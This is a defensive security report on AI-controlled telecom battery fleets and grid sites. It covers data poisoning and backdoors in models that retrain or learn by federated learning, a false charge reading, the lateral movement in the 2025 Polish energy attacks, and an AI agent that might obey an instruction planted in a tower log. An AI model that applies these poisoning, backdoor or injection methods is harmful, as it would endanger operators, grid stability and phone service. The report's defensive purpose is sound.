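Some models keep learning after installation. *SAJD* (Rahman, Hossen and colleagues, 2025) describes a jamming detector that monitors its own performance and retrains on new data from the network. On a testbed, it coped better with unfamiliar interference than a detector trained once on hand-labelled examples. But an attacker can influence this kind of retraining by supplying misleading data, which is called *data poisoning*. Someone who raised the interference around a few towers very slowly might lead later versions of a detector to treat jamming as normal.

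In *federated learning*, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which a server averages. An attacker who controls a site can send doctored changes. According to Sen and Dasgupta's *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), the server has trouble spotting them because it cannot see the data behind each change and because honest sites also differ from one another. Some systems encrypt each site's contribution to protect privacy, which makes inspection even harder.

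The simplest case is a model that learns a single average from the sites' reports. If attackers control a share *f* of the data, the model learns:

(1 − f) × honest average + f × attackers' average

Suppose 2,100 towers use an average of 4 kilowatts each. The operator trains a model on their reports and keeps enough charge in each battery to last three hours, according to the model's prediction. The attackers' sites all report using no power. The last column assumes that the model learns the median (the middle value) instead of the average, and that reports from the other sites follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a kilowatt.

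| Sites controlled | Share of data | Real backup time, average | Real backup time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1% | 2 h 58 min | 3 h |
| 210 | 10% | 2 h 42 min | 2 h 57 min |
| 630 | 30% | 2 h 6 min | 2 h 47 min |

With the average, the damage grows in proportion to the attackers' share of the data and to how far their reports are from the true values. The median limits the effect of extreme reports, but it fails once the attackers control half of the data. A report of no consumption from a working tower is also easy to reject. If the attackers report a believable 3 kilowatts from 210 sites instead, the backup time calculated from the average falls by less than five minutes.

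A small share of the fleet can supply a large share of the data on a particular situation. If only 50 of the 2,100 sites experience extreme cold, an attacker who controls ten of them has 0.5 per cent of the fleet but supplies 20 per cent of the model's data on batteries in extreme cold.

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker trains the model to make a chosen mistake only when a rare signal appears, such as an odd sequence of readings. Sites the attacker doesn't control never produce that signal, so all the training examples of it come from the attacker. The model still performs well in ordinary tests because they do not include the signal.

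### A false charge reading at one tower

A hypothetical tower has a 70-kilowatt-hour battery, about the average that Elisa's figures imply, and its radios use 4 kilowatts. The operator wants to keep at least 14 kilowatt-hours for power cuts, enough to run the radios for three and a half hours. The battery currently holds 28 kilowatt-hours, but an attacker has added 28 to the reading, so the central controller receives 56.

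When the grid runs short of power, the controller looks for batteries with charge to spare. One tower's battery reads 80 per cent full, so the controller switches the tower to battery power. It calculates that the battery can run the site for ten and a half hours before reaching the reserve. The battery actually reaches the reserve after three and a half hours, but the reading still shows 42 kilowatt-hours, so the discharge continues.

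If a power cut begins after five hours, the battery has 8 kilowatt-hours left and the radios lose power two hours later. The operator's screen shows nine hours of battery power, so the staff may well send their mobile generator to another tower. Without a power cut, the battery runs down after seven hours, the site returns to grid power and phone users notice nothing. A fixed voltage limit in the tower's own power controller would end the discharge earlier, regardless of the model's commands.

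Comparing energy in and out would catch the false reading:

expected charge = last known charge + (efficiency × energy in) − energy out

Suppose the battery was last full, at 70 kilowatt-hours, two days ago. Since then, meters have recorded 21 kilowatt-hours going in and 62 coming out. At 95 per cent charging efficiency, about 20 of the 21 were stored. The expected charge is 70 + 20 − 62, or 28 kilowatt-hours, half the reading. Software that raised an alarm at a difference of 3.5 kilowatt-hours, or 5 per cent of the battery's capacity, would have stopped the site from taking part.

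Yang and colleagues recommend a similar check inside an inverter. It would compare the power entering and leaving with the change in the internal voltage, and raise an alarm if they did not match.

The check has to start from a charge that the operator knows is correct, and a full battery is a convenient starting point. If the software compared only the hourly changes, it would find nothing wrong, because the false reading and the real charge both fall by 4 kilowatt-hours an hour.

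After that, meter errors build up. If the battery handles 40 kilowatt-hours a day and the meters are off by 2 per cent in the same direction, the calculation drifts by 0.8 kilowatt-hours a day and would set off a false alarm within five days. The operator would have to either charge each battery fully every few days and give up some trading income, or accept a wider margin of error, within which an attack could go undetected.

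Many batteries calculate their charge from the current flowing in and out. If the energy check uses the same current sensor, an attacker who falsifies that sensor's readings falsifies both the charge figure and the check. The check should use a separate meter, such as the one on the rectifier.

### Where the defences fail

Adding sensors helps only if one attack cannot reach all of them. Yang and colleagues warn that a radio signal can affect several sensors at once, so three identical sensors on one circuit board may agree on the same wrong value. Likewise, two satellite receivers on one mast will pick up the same false signal. A sensor that works on a different principle is more useful, even if it is less precise. For timing, this could be a good local clock that runs independently of the satellites.

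The quality of that clock determines what it can detect. By Sharma and colleagues' figures, a common type of quartz clock can drift by about one nanosecond per second on its own, which would hide the 50-minute attack. A rubidium atomic clock drifts about a hundred times less, so an attacker who stayed within its normal drift would need more than 40 hours to push a base station past the limit. However, fitting a rubidium clock at every site is expensive.

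Comparing a site with its neighbours works well against an attacker with a short-range transmitter. If one of five solar inverters on the same hillside reports half the output of the rest, the operator should inspect it. The comparison fails if the attacker controls three of the five. An attacker therefore needs a majority only of the group the operator compares, which may be far smaller than the fleet.

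With satellite timing, by contrast, the warning sign is base stations drifting together, because they follow the same master clock. Sharma and colleagues, who work for the equipment maker Ericsson, look for this shared drift. In their simulations of three base stations, the method detected 96 per cent of attacks with a drift of half a nanosecond per second within five minutes, but only 23 per cent at a fifth of that speed. A longer observation period would help detect the slower attacks.

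The false-alarm rate was 0.8 per cent per five-minute period. If the operator treated each period separately, that would mean about two false alarms a day for every master clock, so the method needs other evidence to support it. It also needs at least two base stations per clock, which rules out many rural sites. If the base stations have no time source other than the false one, they all follow it and report no drift.

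These results still need testing in the field. The Austrian operator A1 has begun using its cell sites together to detect tampering with satellite signals, but Telecompaper's *A1 deploys GNSS tampering detection on mobile network* describes trials at only a few sites in Austria and Slovenia.

*Adversarial training* teaches a model to give the right answer despite doctored inputs. Gajjar and colleagues retrained their jamming detector on 1,500 ordinary examples and 10,500 doctored ones, with changes of seven sizes. This worked better than *defensive distillation*, which tries to make a model less sensitive to small changes, but the attackers overcame both defences by making larger changes. Other checks can spot larger changes more easily, so the training is still useful alongside them.

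Training of this kind can do little about the false battery reading, because a charge of 80 per cent is an ordinary value and the model responded to it correctly. Only another measurement can show that the battery is emptier than it appears.

The hardest case is an attacker who falsifies data for the whole fleet at once, for example by altering readings in the central database. If each of 2,100 batteries appeared to hold 28 kilowatt-hours more than it did, the operator would be counting on about 59 megawatt-hours that did not exist. No site would look odd beside its neighbours, and the grid operator's measurements would not reveal the problem at first, because the batteries would deliver the promised power until they ran out.

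Each site can run the energy check locally on its own raw readings, so an attacker cannot defeat the check just by altering the central database. The operator also needs evidence from outside its own systems, such as the electricity company's meter readings or measurements taken by a technician with a handheld tester. If technicians test 21 of the 2,100 sites at random, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one false reading when 10 per cent of sites are affected, but only a 19 per cent chance when 1 per cent are. Spot checks can therefore expose a widespread deception but will usually miss a small one.

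## How an intrusion spreads from one site to others

An attacker who controls the equipment at one tower or substation can falsify its readings or shut it down. To do the same at another site without going there, they need a link between the two sites. Operators build such links so that their staff can run unattended equipment remotely. Security engineers call an attacker's spread from one compromised device or site to others *lateral movement*.

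In the best-documented example, attackers disabled equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025. They also used one of the farms to reach a heat and power plant elsewhere, where they stopped the turbine.

### What links one site to another

A *remote-access gateway* lets staff and contractors log in to a site over the internet. It usually combines a firewall, which blocks unwanted traffic, with a *virtual private network* (VPN), an encrypted connection that puts a remote laptop on the site's network. Anyone can try to log in, because the gateway has to be reachable from the internet. *Multi-factor authentication* requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

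Many sites also have a mobile router, either as a backup or as their only connection. Its SIM card often joins a private access point name (APN) instead of the public internet. The mobile network gives each SIM on the APN a private address and carries its traffic to the company's own systems, so a stranger scanning the internet will not find the device. Whether devices on the APN can also contact each other depends on the network's configuration. If they can, a private APN with 2,100 sites allows connections between about 2.2 million pairs of sites, and most operators need few of them.

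Shared passwords can let an intrusion spread between sites that have no network in common. Equipment often arrives with a default password that appears in the manual, and an installer in a hurry may leave it unchanged or set the same new one everywhere. An attacker who learns the password at one site can try it at all the others.

A contractor that installs remote-control equipment for one utility usually works for others too, and may use the same network layout and account names for all of them. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that such similarities may let attackers who succeed against one customer repeat the attack on others. The warning followed attacks on American water utilities in July 2026, which caused flooding and loss of water pressure. One organisation found altered PLC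 programs at several of its sites.

Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. The typical target was a PLC connected directly to a mobile modem. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised even utilities with mature security to check their outside connections, because the attackers were also targeting modems installed by vendors and contractors, which a utility may not know about.

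Attackers can also get in through a supplier's network. Micro-Comm, which supplies American water utilities and can reach its devices remotely, discovered a breach on 31 July 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company told customers that the breach was unrelated to the attacks on water systems, and a co-owner said the files the hackers released contained no passwords or remote-access data. The case doesn't prove that attackers have used a supplier to reach utilities, but it shows that a supplier's remote access could give them a reason to try.

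### The attack on 30 wind and solar farms

The January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, covers the attacks on the farms. Each farm feeds electricity into the grid through an unattended substation, which the regional grid company monitors and controls through a remote terminal unit (RTU).

Every affected farm had a Fortinet gateway whose VPN was reachable from the internet and accepted accounts without multi-factor authentication. Some gateways had also had serious software flaws, in some cases for long periods. The attackers erased most of the evidence by resetting the gateways to factory settings, so it is unclear how they first got in.

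CERT Polska had intelligence that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. The attackers could therefore have used a single stolen password to get into many of the gateways, which would explain how they reached so many farms. But they could also have exploited a flaw common to all the gateways, and the surviving logs are not enough to determine which method they used.

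Many farms had divided their networks into segments so that an intruder in one could not easily reach another. This did not help, because the attackers had administrator rights on the gateway that enforced the division. They probably used those rights to obtain the password of an account with access to every segment. Without such an account, they could have changed the gateway's rules instead.

At most of the farms, the RTU was a Hitachi model that still had a default account. The attackers used the account to install damaged firmware, which made the RTU restart endlessly. The file had a version number that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original elsewhere and prepared it in advance. They could prepare the file once and reuse it at many farms.

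A signature check should have rejected the damaged firmware. Some of the RTUs had one, but it was off by default and none of the owners had switched it on. Even switching it on might not have been enough, because attackers could bypass the check through a flaw that Hitachi fixed in a later version.

Other farms used controllers made by Mikronika, also with default passwords, and the attackers deleted the controllers' files. Mikronika recovered part of the logs, which show that the attackers scanned the networks and tried to log in at all of these farms on Christmas Day, four days before the damage. At two sites, the attackers disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the faulty equipment. They got in through a default account that would have been inactive if the installer had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

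The strongest evidence for separate passwords comes from the Windows computers that displayed the state of some substations. The attackers logged in without guessing to computers that had the installer's usual password, and ran software that destroyed their data. They tried and failed to break into computers that had a different password, and left those undamaged. The report does not give the number of computers in each group, but the comparison is fair because the attackers and the type of equipment were the same.

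The destruction was at least partly automatic. The attackers' software worked through the devices in order of network address, and if it failed on one, it did not continue to the rest of that segment.

With the RTUs out of action, the grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Analyses indicated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time, but that may not hold for a larger group of farms or a day when the grid had less power to spare.

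The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* makes the more alarming claim that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. The two statements are compatible, because the attackers also hit a large combined heat and power plant that day. The plant generates electricity and uses the leftover heat to warm buildings for nearly half a million customers. That number may be the origin of the British figure, although CERT Polska does not estimate how many people might have lost electricity.

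At the large plant, suspicious activity went back to March 2025. The attackers had obtained administrator rights over the company's whole office network, and they used its central management system to send data-destroying software to the computers. Security software stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where it had begun.

### From a wind farm to a power plant

A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, also had an interruption that morning. Its staff first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the interruption only for information. The response team investigated anyway because it knew of the other attacks. It needed more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its findings in August 2026 in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

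The attackers had taken this route:

1. They entered a wind farm's network through its internet-facing gateway.
2. From there, they logged in to the mobile router that connected the farm to the regional grid company.
3. The router's SIM card belonged to the grid company's private APN, so they could send their own traffic into that network.
4. They searched the private APN and found a PLC with a built-in modem at the heat and power plant. It still had its default administrator password.
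5. The PLC was also connected to the plant's internal network, which let them reach the controllers for the turbine and the water treatment.

To prevent a hacked farm from endangering its systems, the grid company had required all communication with the farm's RTU to use a serial link, a simple connection that carried only a specialised protocol for readings and commands. The farm complied, but the requirement governed how data travelled, "not how the device carrying it was administered", as The Hacker News put it. The router had another port for administration, which was connected to a part of the farm's network that the hacked gateway managed.

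The installer had changed the router's default password, and it is unknown how the attackers got the new one. The Hacker News checked the published flaws in the router's own software and found none that would give the password to an outsider. The attackers may have used an unpublished flaw or found the password somewhere on the farm's network.

The attackers began scanning the private APN on 18 December and reached the plant's network the same day. They then tried to log in to the plant's own firewall. One username they tried was associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites. They apparently hoped that this contractor had also worked at the plant and used the same account there. The attempt failed, as did another one three days later.

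On Sunday 21 December, the attackers scanned the plant's internal network. In one part of the network, they started with the address of the main control system, so they may already have known where it was. On Christmas Day they connected to three PLCs, probably to prepare for the attack. They had spent a week studying the plant.

They returned on 29 December at about 5:30 a.m., switched the PLCs to a mode that stops their programs, and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them. At around 7 a.m. the steam turbine stopped, along with the equipment that treats the plant's process water. The attackers also disabled ten pieces of network equipment, much as they had at the farms.

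The staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m. and quickly restored the plant by reloading the PLCs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity. The attackers were still in the network during the repairs and stayed until about 10:10 a.m. Before leaving, they wrecked the PLC they had come through, and then reset the wind farm's router and gateway.

The investigators could reconstruct the route only because some logs were out of the attackers' reach. The mobile operator had kept its own records of the router's traffic, and the router's old software version happened to preserve the list of logins through a factory reset.

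Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* points out that the attackers were active for more than ten days before they did damage. Industrial equipment tends to exchange the same messages with the same partners all day, so a scan or a new connection is easy to spot. Netresec teaches courses on this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in recommending it. But the plant's traffic records contained the scans and the failed logins, and an alarm on either could have given the staff a week's warning.

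### Why the devices could reach one another

The wind farm and the plant had no reason to exchange data, but they could because the private APN lacked *client isolation*, which restricts each device to contacting the company's central systems. Without it, devices at distant sites can reach each other much as they could on a single office network.

Failing to isolate sites from each other is an easy mistake to miss, because everything works normally without isolation. Responsibility was also divided. The grid company managed the private APN and a mobile operator carried the traffic, while the farm and the plant each had equipment with a SIM card for it. Without a test, neither site could tell from its own equipment how well the network separated it from the others.

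CERT Polska surveyed several organisations that use private APNs and found that this configuration was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in many other countries, but it published no percentages, so the share of networks at risk is unknown. It knows of no earlier attack that reached an industrial network through a private APN. Attackers may not have thought of it, or they may have erased the evidence more thoroughly than they did in Poland. The number of such networks is growing, since utilities are investing in several kinds of private mobile network, according to Fierce Network's *Utilities embrace private networks. Attackers are embracing them too*.

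The Polish attackers had to hack a gateway and a router before they could enter the private APN. At an unattended site, a thief might get in by opening the equipment and taking the SIM card. Some mobile networks accept a SIM only in the modem it belongs to, but a thief who takes the whole router has that modem too.

### Static Tundra or Sandworm

Most experts agree that the attackers worked for the Russian state, but they disagree about which group it was. In January, CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group that the network company Cisco calls Static Tundra. The attackers had worked through hacked servers and Cisco routers, which communicated in ways that largely matched earlier descriptions of that group's infrastructure. Static Tundra was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

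The security company ESET, whose software blocked the data-destroying program at a Polish energy company, attributed the program with medium confidence to another group, Sandworm, which investigators commonly place in Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. The program resembled one that ESET had already linked to Sandworm in Ukraine. Both skipped certain folders and treated small files differently from large ones, and the attackers distributed both in a similar way. ESET also knew of no other group that had recently used such software against targets in the European Union.

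CERT Polska had also noticed similarities with Sandworm's tools, but considered them too general to prove anything. ESET acknowledges one point against its own theory, that Sandworm had previously kept its operations in Poland secret or disguised them as ransomware. The security company Dragos agrees with ESET in substance. Its *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to the group behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which ESET attributes to Sandworm.

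Both findings could be right if one group broke in and then handed over to the other. ESET could not see how the attackers first got in, and it had confirmed such a handover in Ukraine in 2025. However, the infrastructure that pointed to Static Tundra was still in use when the attackers deployed the destructive software. If there was a handover, the two groups must have shared infrastructure or worked side by side.

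In July 2026, the UK and EU member states attributed the attack on Poland's grid to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* accuses the same unit of sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. Static Tundra is another name for Centre 16, according to OT-ISAC's *Russian FSB Centre 16 Actors Continue Exploiting Vulnerable Routers* (2026), so the governments agreed with the Polish investigators. The governments may have had secret intelligence, but their announcements contain no technical evidence. In August, SecurityWeek's *Novel Private APN Pivot Let Hackers Sabotage Second Polish Energy Facility* still named Sandworm as the attacker.

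The August report on the smaller plant does not name a group. The same attackers were probably responsible, because they came through one of the wind farms and disabled the network equipment in the same way.

The United States and 12 partner countries warned in July 2026 that the Russian unit Centre 16 breaks into infrastructure companies through routers with weak passwords or outdated technology, and that its targets include telecom companies, according to Nextgov's *Russian hackers exploit weak router security to breach critical infrastructure* (2026). The unit picks its targets opportunistically, so it could still attack an operator of no obvious interest to Russia.

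### What carries over to AI sites

The Polish reports do not describe AI control at any of the farms or plants. The only AI they mention is a language model that probably wrote most of the script the attackers used to destroy files at a manufacturer on the same day. The script used a slower method than simply overwriting each file.

An intruder could move between AI-controlled sites in almost the same way as between conventional ones, because both use the same kinds of gateway, router and mobile network. The industrial computer that the Finnish researchers installed at the Telia tower connected a 4G modem to the power controller, much as the PLC at the Polish plant connected a private APN to the plant's machinery. A tower with an AI server has one more computer for an intruder to find. If a private APN doesn't isolate the towers from each other, someone who got into one could try its server's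 administrator password at all the others and, where it worked, copy the model or change its inputs.

The farms kept generating after they lost contact with the grid companies because their turbines and solar panels did not need outside instructions. A tower that takes battery commands from a central model can also keep running if its power controller returns to grid power when the commands stop, but a site whose equipment waits for the next instruction may stop working.

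The finding about grid stability also needs to be recalculated for each fleet. For example, 2,100 towers that draw 4 kilowatts each use 8.4 megawatts in total, less than many individual wind farms produce. Switching them all off would barely affect the power grid, but it would disrupt phone service.

The attackers in Poland wanted to cause damage, and it was visible within hours. Someone who wanted to mislead a model would try to stay hidden, and the Polish attacks don't show how well that would work. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other US agencies, 2026) describes a closer example. The attackers in that campaign altered PLC programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone knowing.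 In one reported case, they installed their own remote-access software on victims' modems. A model that took its readings from the same PLCs could have been deceived along with the staff.

Better AI would not have saved the turbine at the Polish plant, because PLCs that an intruder has stopped do not respond to requests from a model or from staff.

### Keeping an intruder at one site

Every step of the route from the wind farm to the turbine had a possible defence, and each defence has a gap.

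| Step in the attack | What could have stopped it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Into the wind farm's gateway | Multi-factor authentication | An attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway |
| From the gateway to the mobile router | Closing the router's administration port to the farm's network | Someone who opens the cabinet and plugs in a laptop |
| From the farm to the plant | Isolation between devices on the private APN | An attack that comes from the central systems |
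| Into the plant's PLC | A unique password, and no administration over the mobile network | An attacker who has stolen that password and found another way to log in |
| From that PLC to the turbine's controllers | A short list of permitted connections | A harmful command sent over a permitted connection |

Isolation is probably the best value, because the company that runs the private APN can switch it on centrally, without sending technicians to every site. It greatly reduces *c*, the chance in the earlier calculation that one intrusion becomes a fleet-wide loss. CERT Polska recommends it first. If some devices need to communicate, the owner should assume that an attacker will gain control of one and consider what the attacker could reach from it.

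In mobile networks, neighbouring base stations exchange messages when a phone moves from one to the next. If each of 2,100 base stations had six neighbours, the operator would need to allow only 6,300 connections, compared with 2.2 million if every station could connect to every other. An intruder could still move from neighbour to neighbour, but would have to break into each one. The operator can also restrict these connections to handover messages and keep the administration of the equipment separate.

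A company that only has a SIM card in somebody else's private APN cannot switch on device isolation itself, but it can ask for proof that isolation is on, or connect two test devices and see whether one can reach the other. CERT Polska advises such companies to trust the private APN no more than the internet if they have no say in its configuration and cannot check its security. In practice, that means putting a firewall between the mobile router and the site's equipment.

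Nine days before the Polish report came out, the FBI and EPA listed private APNs among the "isolated architectures" that water utilities should consider. Attackers were finding PLCs on the public internet, and a private APN would have hidden them. But a private APN does not protect a PLC from another device on the same APN, so a utility that follows the American advice should also take the Polish precautions.

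Passwords, like keys, should differ from site to site. Each contractor needs a separate account for each customer, so that the customer can close it when the job ends. The operator can't expect anyone to remember 2,100 passwords, so it has to keep them in a central store, which becomes a valuable target. Separate passwords also have to be hard to steal. At the wind farm, the attackers logged in to the mobile router even though it no longer had its default password.

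An *allowlist* specifies which connections a device may make and blocks all others. A tower's power controller, for example, might only need to send readings to the central controller and receive commands from it. At the Polish plant, the PLC with the modem could reach both the main control system and the equipment that ran the turbine. An allowlist that let it exchange only the data the grid company needed would have confined the attackers to that small PLC.

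The device that enforces the allowlist should not be the one that faces the internet. The wind farms used their gateways for both, so attackers who took over a gateway also controlled its allowlist. Adding a second firewall at each of thousands of sites is expensive. A cheaper option is the filter built into many industrial controllers, provided that an intruder on the gateway cannot change its settings.

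Operators should also send their logs to a separate system as events happen, because the attackers in the Polish case erased what they could reach. On a well-isolated network, towers have no legitimate reason to contact each other, so any attempt to do so is a clear warning.

An allowlist has to let the central controller through, and the sites have to carry out its commands. An intruder who takes over the controller can therefore reach every site without moving from one to another.

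## The central controller, the model supply and shared computing

The central controller is a single point of failure for the whole fleet, but operators cannot simply remove it because they need it to run equipment remotely.

The Polish attackers exploited a similar weakness when they spread data-destroying software through a power plant's own management system. Security software on the individual computers limited the damage. An unattended site also needs a local defence that can block a command from the central controller.

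### From the developer to the site

Suppose an operator buys a new model to schedule its tower batteries. The supplier trains the model, and an equipment vendor packages it to run with the vendor's control software. The operator tests and approves the package. A *managed-service contractor*, an outside firm that runs part of the operator's systems, then installs it on the central controller. If the model runs at the towers, the controller also sends a copy to each tower.

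Once the model is running, software turns its output into commands, such as an order to switch to battery power. Each command travels over the mobile network to the site's gateway and on to the power controller.

| Stage | Who could alter the model | Who could alter a command |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The model supplier, or anyone who can change its training data | The supplier, by training the model to choose badly in certain conditions |
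| Packaging | The equipment vendor | The vendor, whose software turns the model's output into commands |
| Approval | The operator's engineers | The same engineers, who set limits such as the minimum battery charge |
| Distribution | The operator or the contractor, if they have administrator rights on the central controller | The same people, who can also issue commands directly |
| On site | Anyone who controls the site's computer | Anyone who controls the gateway or the power controller |

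A digital signature protects a model only after the operator has approved and signed it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recommends that operators sign every software network function they approve, and that their servers refuse to run anything else. A site with this check can reject a model that a contractor or intruder changed after approval. But if somebody poisoned the supplier's training data, the operator will unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

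Engineers can compare two versions of an ordinary program line by line, but a new version of a model may differ from the old one in every weight, and engineers cannot tell from the weights what the model will do. The operator can run a year of recorded readings through both versions and investigate the largest disagreements, but this would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a rare signal. Fixed limits at the site are more dependable because they block a dangerous command wherever in the chain the fault arose.

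Contractors' access can be as dangerous as the operator's own. Under the UK code, contractors who can reach an operator's *management plane*, the systems that configure and monitor the network, must meet the same security principles as the operator. The operator must also be able to control and monitor their access independently. Read-only accounts need restrictions too, because network equipment commonly treats anyone on its management interface as trusted, and someone with read-only access may easily find a way to make changes.

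Attackers can also reach the controller through engineers' laptops. Telecom companies have traditionally let staff read email and administer the network on the same machine, so a single phishing email could give an attacker access to the controller. The code now requires operators to use separate workstations for the two tasks, though the separation can be logical rather than physical.

### Network oversight functions and assumed compromise

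A central controller for a mobile network would normally be a network oversight function, the UK code's term for systems that control critical network functions. Other examples are login services, monitoring systems and the software that assigns work to servers.

Automation that can affect a large part of the network is likely to count as one too, because it normally controls other critical functions.

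For these systems, the department recommends *assumed compromise*. Operators should assume that highly capable attackers are targeting their oversight functions and may have got in unnoticed. Attacks on the management plane tend to be quiet, and some may last for years. Operators should therefore make it hard for an intruder to stay, by using secure boot and periodically rebuilding each system to an up-to-date, known-good state.

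If an operator wipes and rebuilds its controller every week from clean copies, malicious software on it lasts a week at most, and three and a half days on average if the intruder breaks in at a random time. But the intruder can return at once if the rebuilt system has the same flaw or still accepts the same stolen password, so the operator also has to patch the software and replace the passwords during the rebuild.

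The code also advises operators not to run this kind of controlling software on the servers it manages, since an attack on those servers could then disable the tool for repairing them. An AI-RAN operator would go against the code in two ways if it tried to save money by running the central controller on its own towers' spare computing capacity. The controller would be running on servers it manages, and those servers would be in towers, which belong to the exposed edge.

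### An AI agent that can reconfigure the network

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. *Deadline-Driven Hierarchical Agentic Resource Sharing for AI Services and RAN Functions* (2026) describes a research design for AI-RAN in which a language-model agent decides where radio functions and AI services should run. A conventional algorithm below it divides the computing power as demand changes.

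If an agent like this could move radio functions across a whole region, it would almost certainly be a network oversight function. A British operator would have to keep it out of towers and cabinets and give it only the permissions its task required. A named person would have to be responsible for it. The operator should also consider how easily staff could undo its changes or take over manually.

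The code's advice to take data from a trusted source is harder to follow, because the agent needs readings from the towers, which the code treats as exposed. An intruder at one tower could falsify its traffic figures or write a log message containing an instruction that a language model might obey. The operator can convert readings to numbers within plausible ranges before passing them to the agent, and withhold free text.

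An operator can more easily decide what the agent may do by assuming that an attacker already controls it and working out the worst result. If the agent can switch off any cell, the worst result is a regional outage. If a separate program with fixed rules lets it switch off only cells whose neighbours have spare capacity, and no more than 20 an hour, the attacker could do only limited damage before staff noticed.

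To rebuild an agent, the operator has to reinstall its weights and restore its standing instructions, its permissions and the list of tools it can use. Some agents keep notes from earlier tasks, and an attacker's instruction in those notes would survive a rebuild that copied them back. Starting with empty notes is safer, but the agent loses anything useful it had recorded. The operator must also compare the network's settings with the approved ones, because rebuilding the agent does not undo changes the old one made.

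### What a hijacked battery fleet could do

Elisa's figures of 150 megawatt-hours and 2,100 sites average about 71 kilowatt-hours per site. If each site draws 5 kilowatts, an intruder who switched every site from grid to battery at once would remove 10.5 megawatts of demand from the Finnish grid. Switching them all back would restore that demand, and if the batteries also began charging at 5 kilowatts each, the swing would be 21 megawatts.

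The Finnish grid can easily absorb the 10.5-megawatt change. Fingrid's *Tender for frequency containment reserves for 2026* gives the national reserve obligations for 2025, which include up to 305 megawatts to cover a sudden shortage of power and up to 293 megawatts for a sudden surplus. The change is less than 4 per cent of either, and Fingrid expected the obligations to be similar in 2026.

Fingrid also limits how much reserve can depend on one component. *Requirements for the Reliability of Reserve Provision* (2026) sets the limit at 70 megawatts for the automatic frequency restoration reserve, the product for which Fingrid approved Elisa's system. That equals 14,000 towers at 5 kilowatts each. A provider can exceed the limit if it has enough duplicate systems, but these mainly guard against breakdowns, and the same stolen password may work on two copies of a controller.

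For phone users, the loss of backup power would be much more serious. At 5 kilowatts, a full 71-kilowatt-hour battery lasts about 14 hours. Elisa put the average charge at 60 to 70 per cent, which would last nine or ten hours. An intruder who disabled the minimum charge and started discharging the batteries in the evening could empty most of them by morning. Phone service would then continue only while grid power was available.

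The next local power cut would then immediately take the affected towers off the air. An attacker could wait for a storm or cause the cut. Even after discovering the attack, the operator would need about three hours to recharge each battery enough for three hours of backup, assuming 5 kilowatts of charging power. Losing the towers matters because the authorities need mobile networks to coordinate repairs during a disturbance, according to an Elisa spokesperson quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Energy storage could halve telecoms networks' electricity costs, Finland's Elisa says*.

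Fingrid bases its physical-security rules on the effect on the grid. It requires measures such as a monitored intruder alarm and cameras at every entrance only from 10 megawatts of approved capacity for a given product. Individual towers are far below that. If Fingrid approved the whole fleet of 2,100 towers for one product, the central controller would be just above the threshold at 5 kilowatts per tower and below it at 4, although the towers would depend on it for backup power in both cases.

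### Synchronised attacks on a national grid

Attackers might do more harm to the grid if they combined many fleets. In a *load-altering attack*, an intruder changes the power use of many devices at once to unbalance supply and demand. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 Hz. If it drops far enough, automatic systems disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse.

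*The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) simulates such attacks on the Swedish grid through batteries, heat pumps, car chargers and similar equipment. The simulated attacks suddenly raised demand by 1,400, 1,675 and 2,130 megawatts, matching the size of three real disturbances. Each increase pushed the frequency below 49.5 Hz, and the largest took it to 49.17 Hz. Sweden had an estimated 1,747 megawatts of such flexible equipment in 2025, so even the smallest attack would have needed 80 per cent of it. The same attack would need less than a fifth of the 8,000 megawatts forecast for 2030.

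In the simulation, alternately raising and lowering demand disturbed the grid frequency more than repeating a change in one direction. Alternating changes of 8 per cent of Swedish generation raised the frequency to 51.11 Hz, compared with 50.48 Hz for a repeated increase. The most effective interval was eight seconds. The tower Telia tested needed about a minute to return to grid power, so towers like it could not switch every eight seconds.

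Myrén and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled all the equipment and could synchronise it. They used a simplified network of nine nodes and placed the whole attack at one node. The simulated frequency drops matched the real events well, but the simulated grid recovered in about 12 seconds, while the Swedish grid takes about 30. The main simulations also left out reserves, power-line limits and protective switches. When they included reserves, the frequency stayed within its normal range after a sudden 1,000-megawatt cut in demand.

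The real disturbances are also evidence against the more alarming reading. Sweden lost 2,130 megawatts of generation in April 2023, and the grid frequency fell to 49.3 Hz. It recovered without reaching 48.8 Hz, where automatic disconnection of customers begins. Unlike a broken generator, an attacker could repeat the shock, but this would still require an enormous amount of power.

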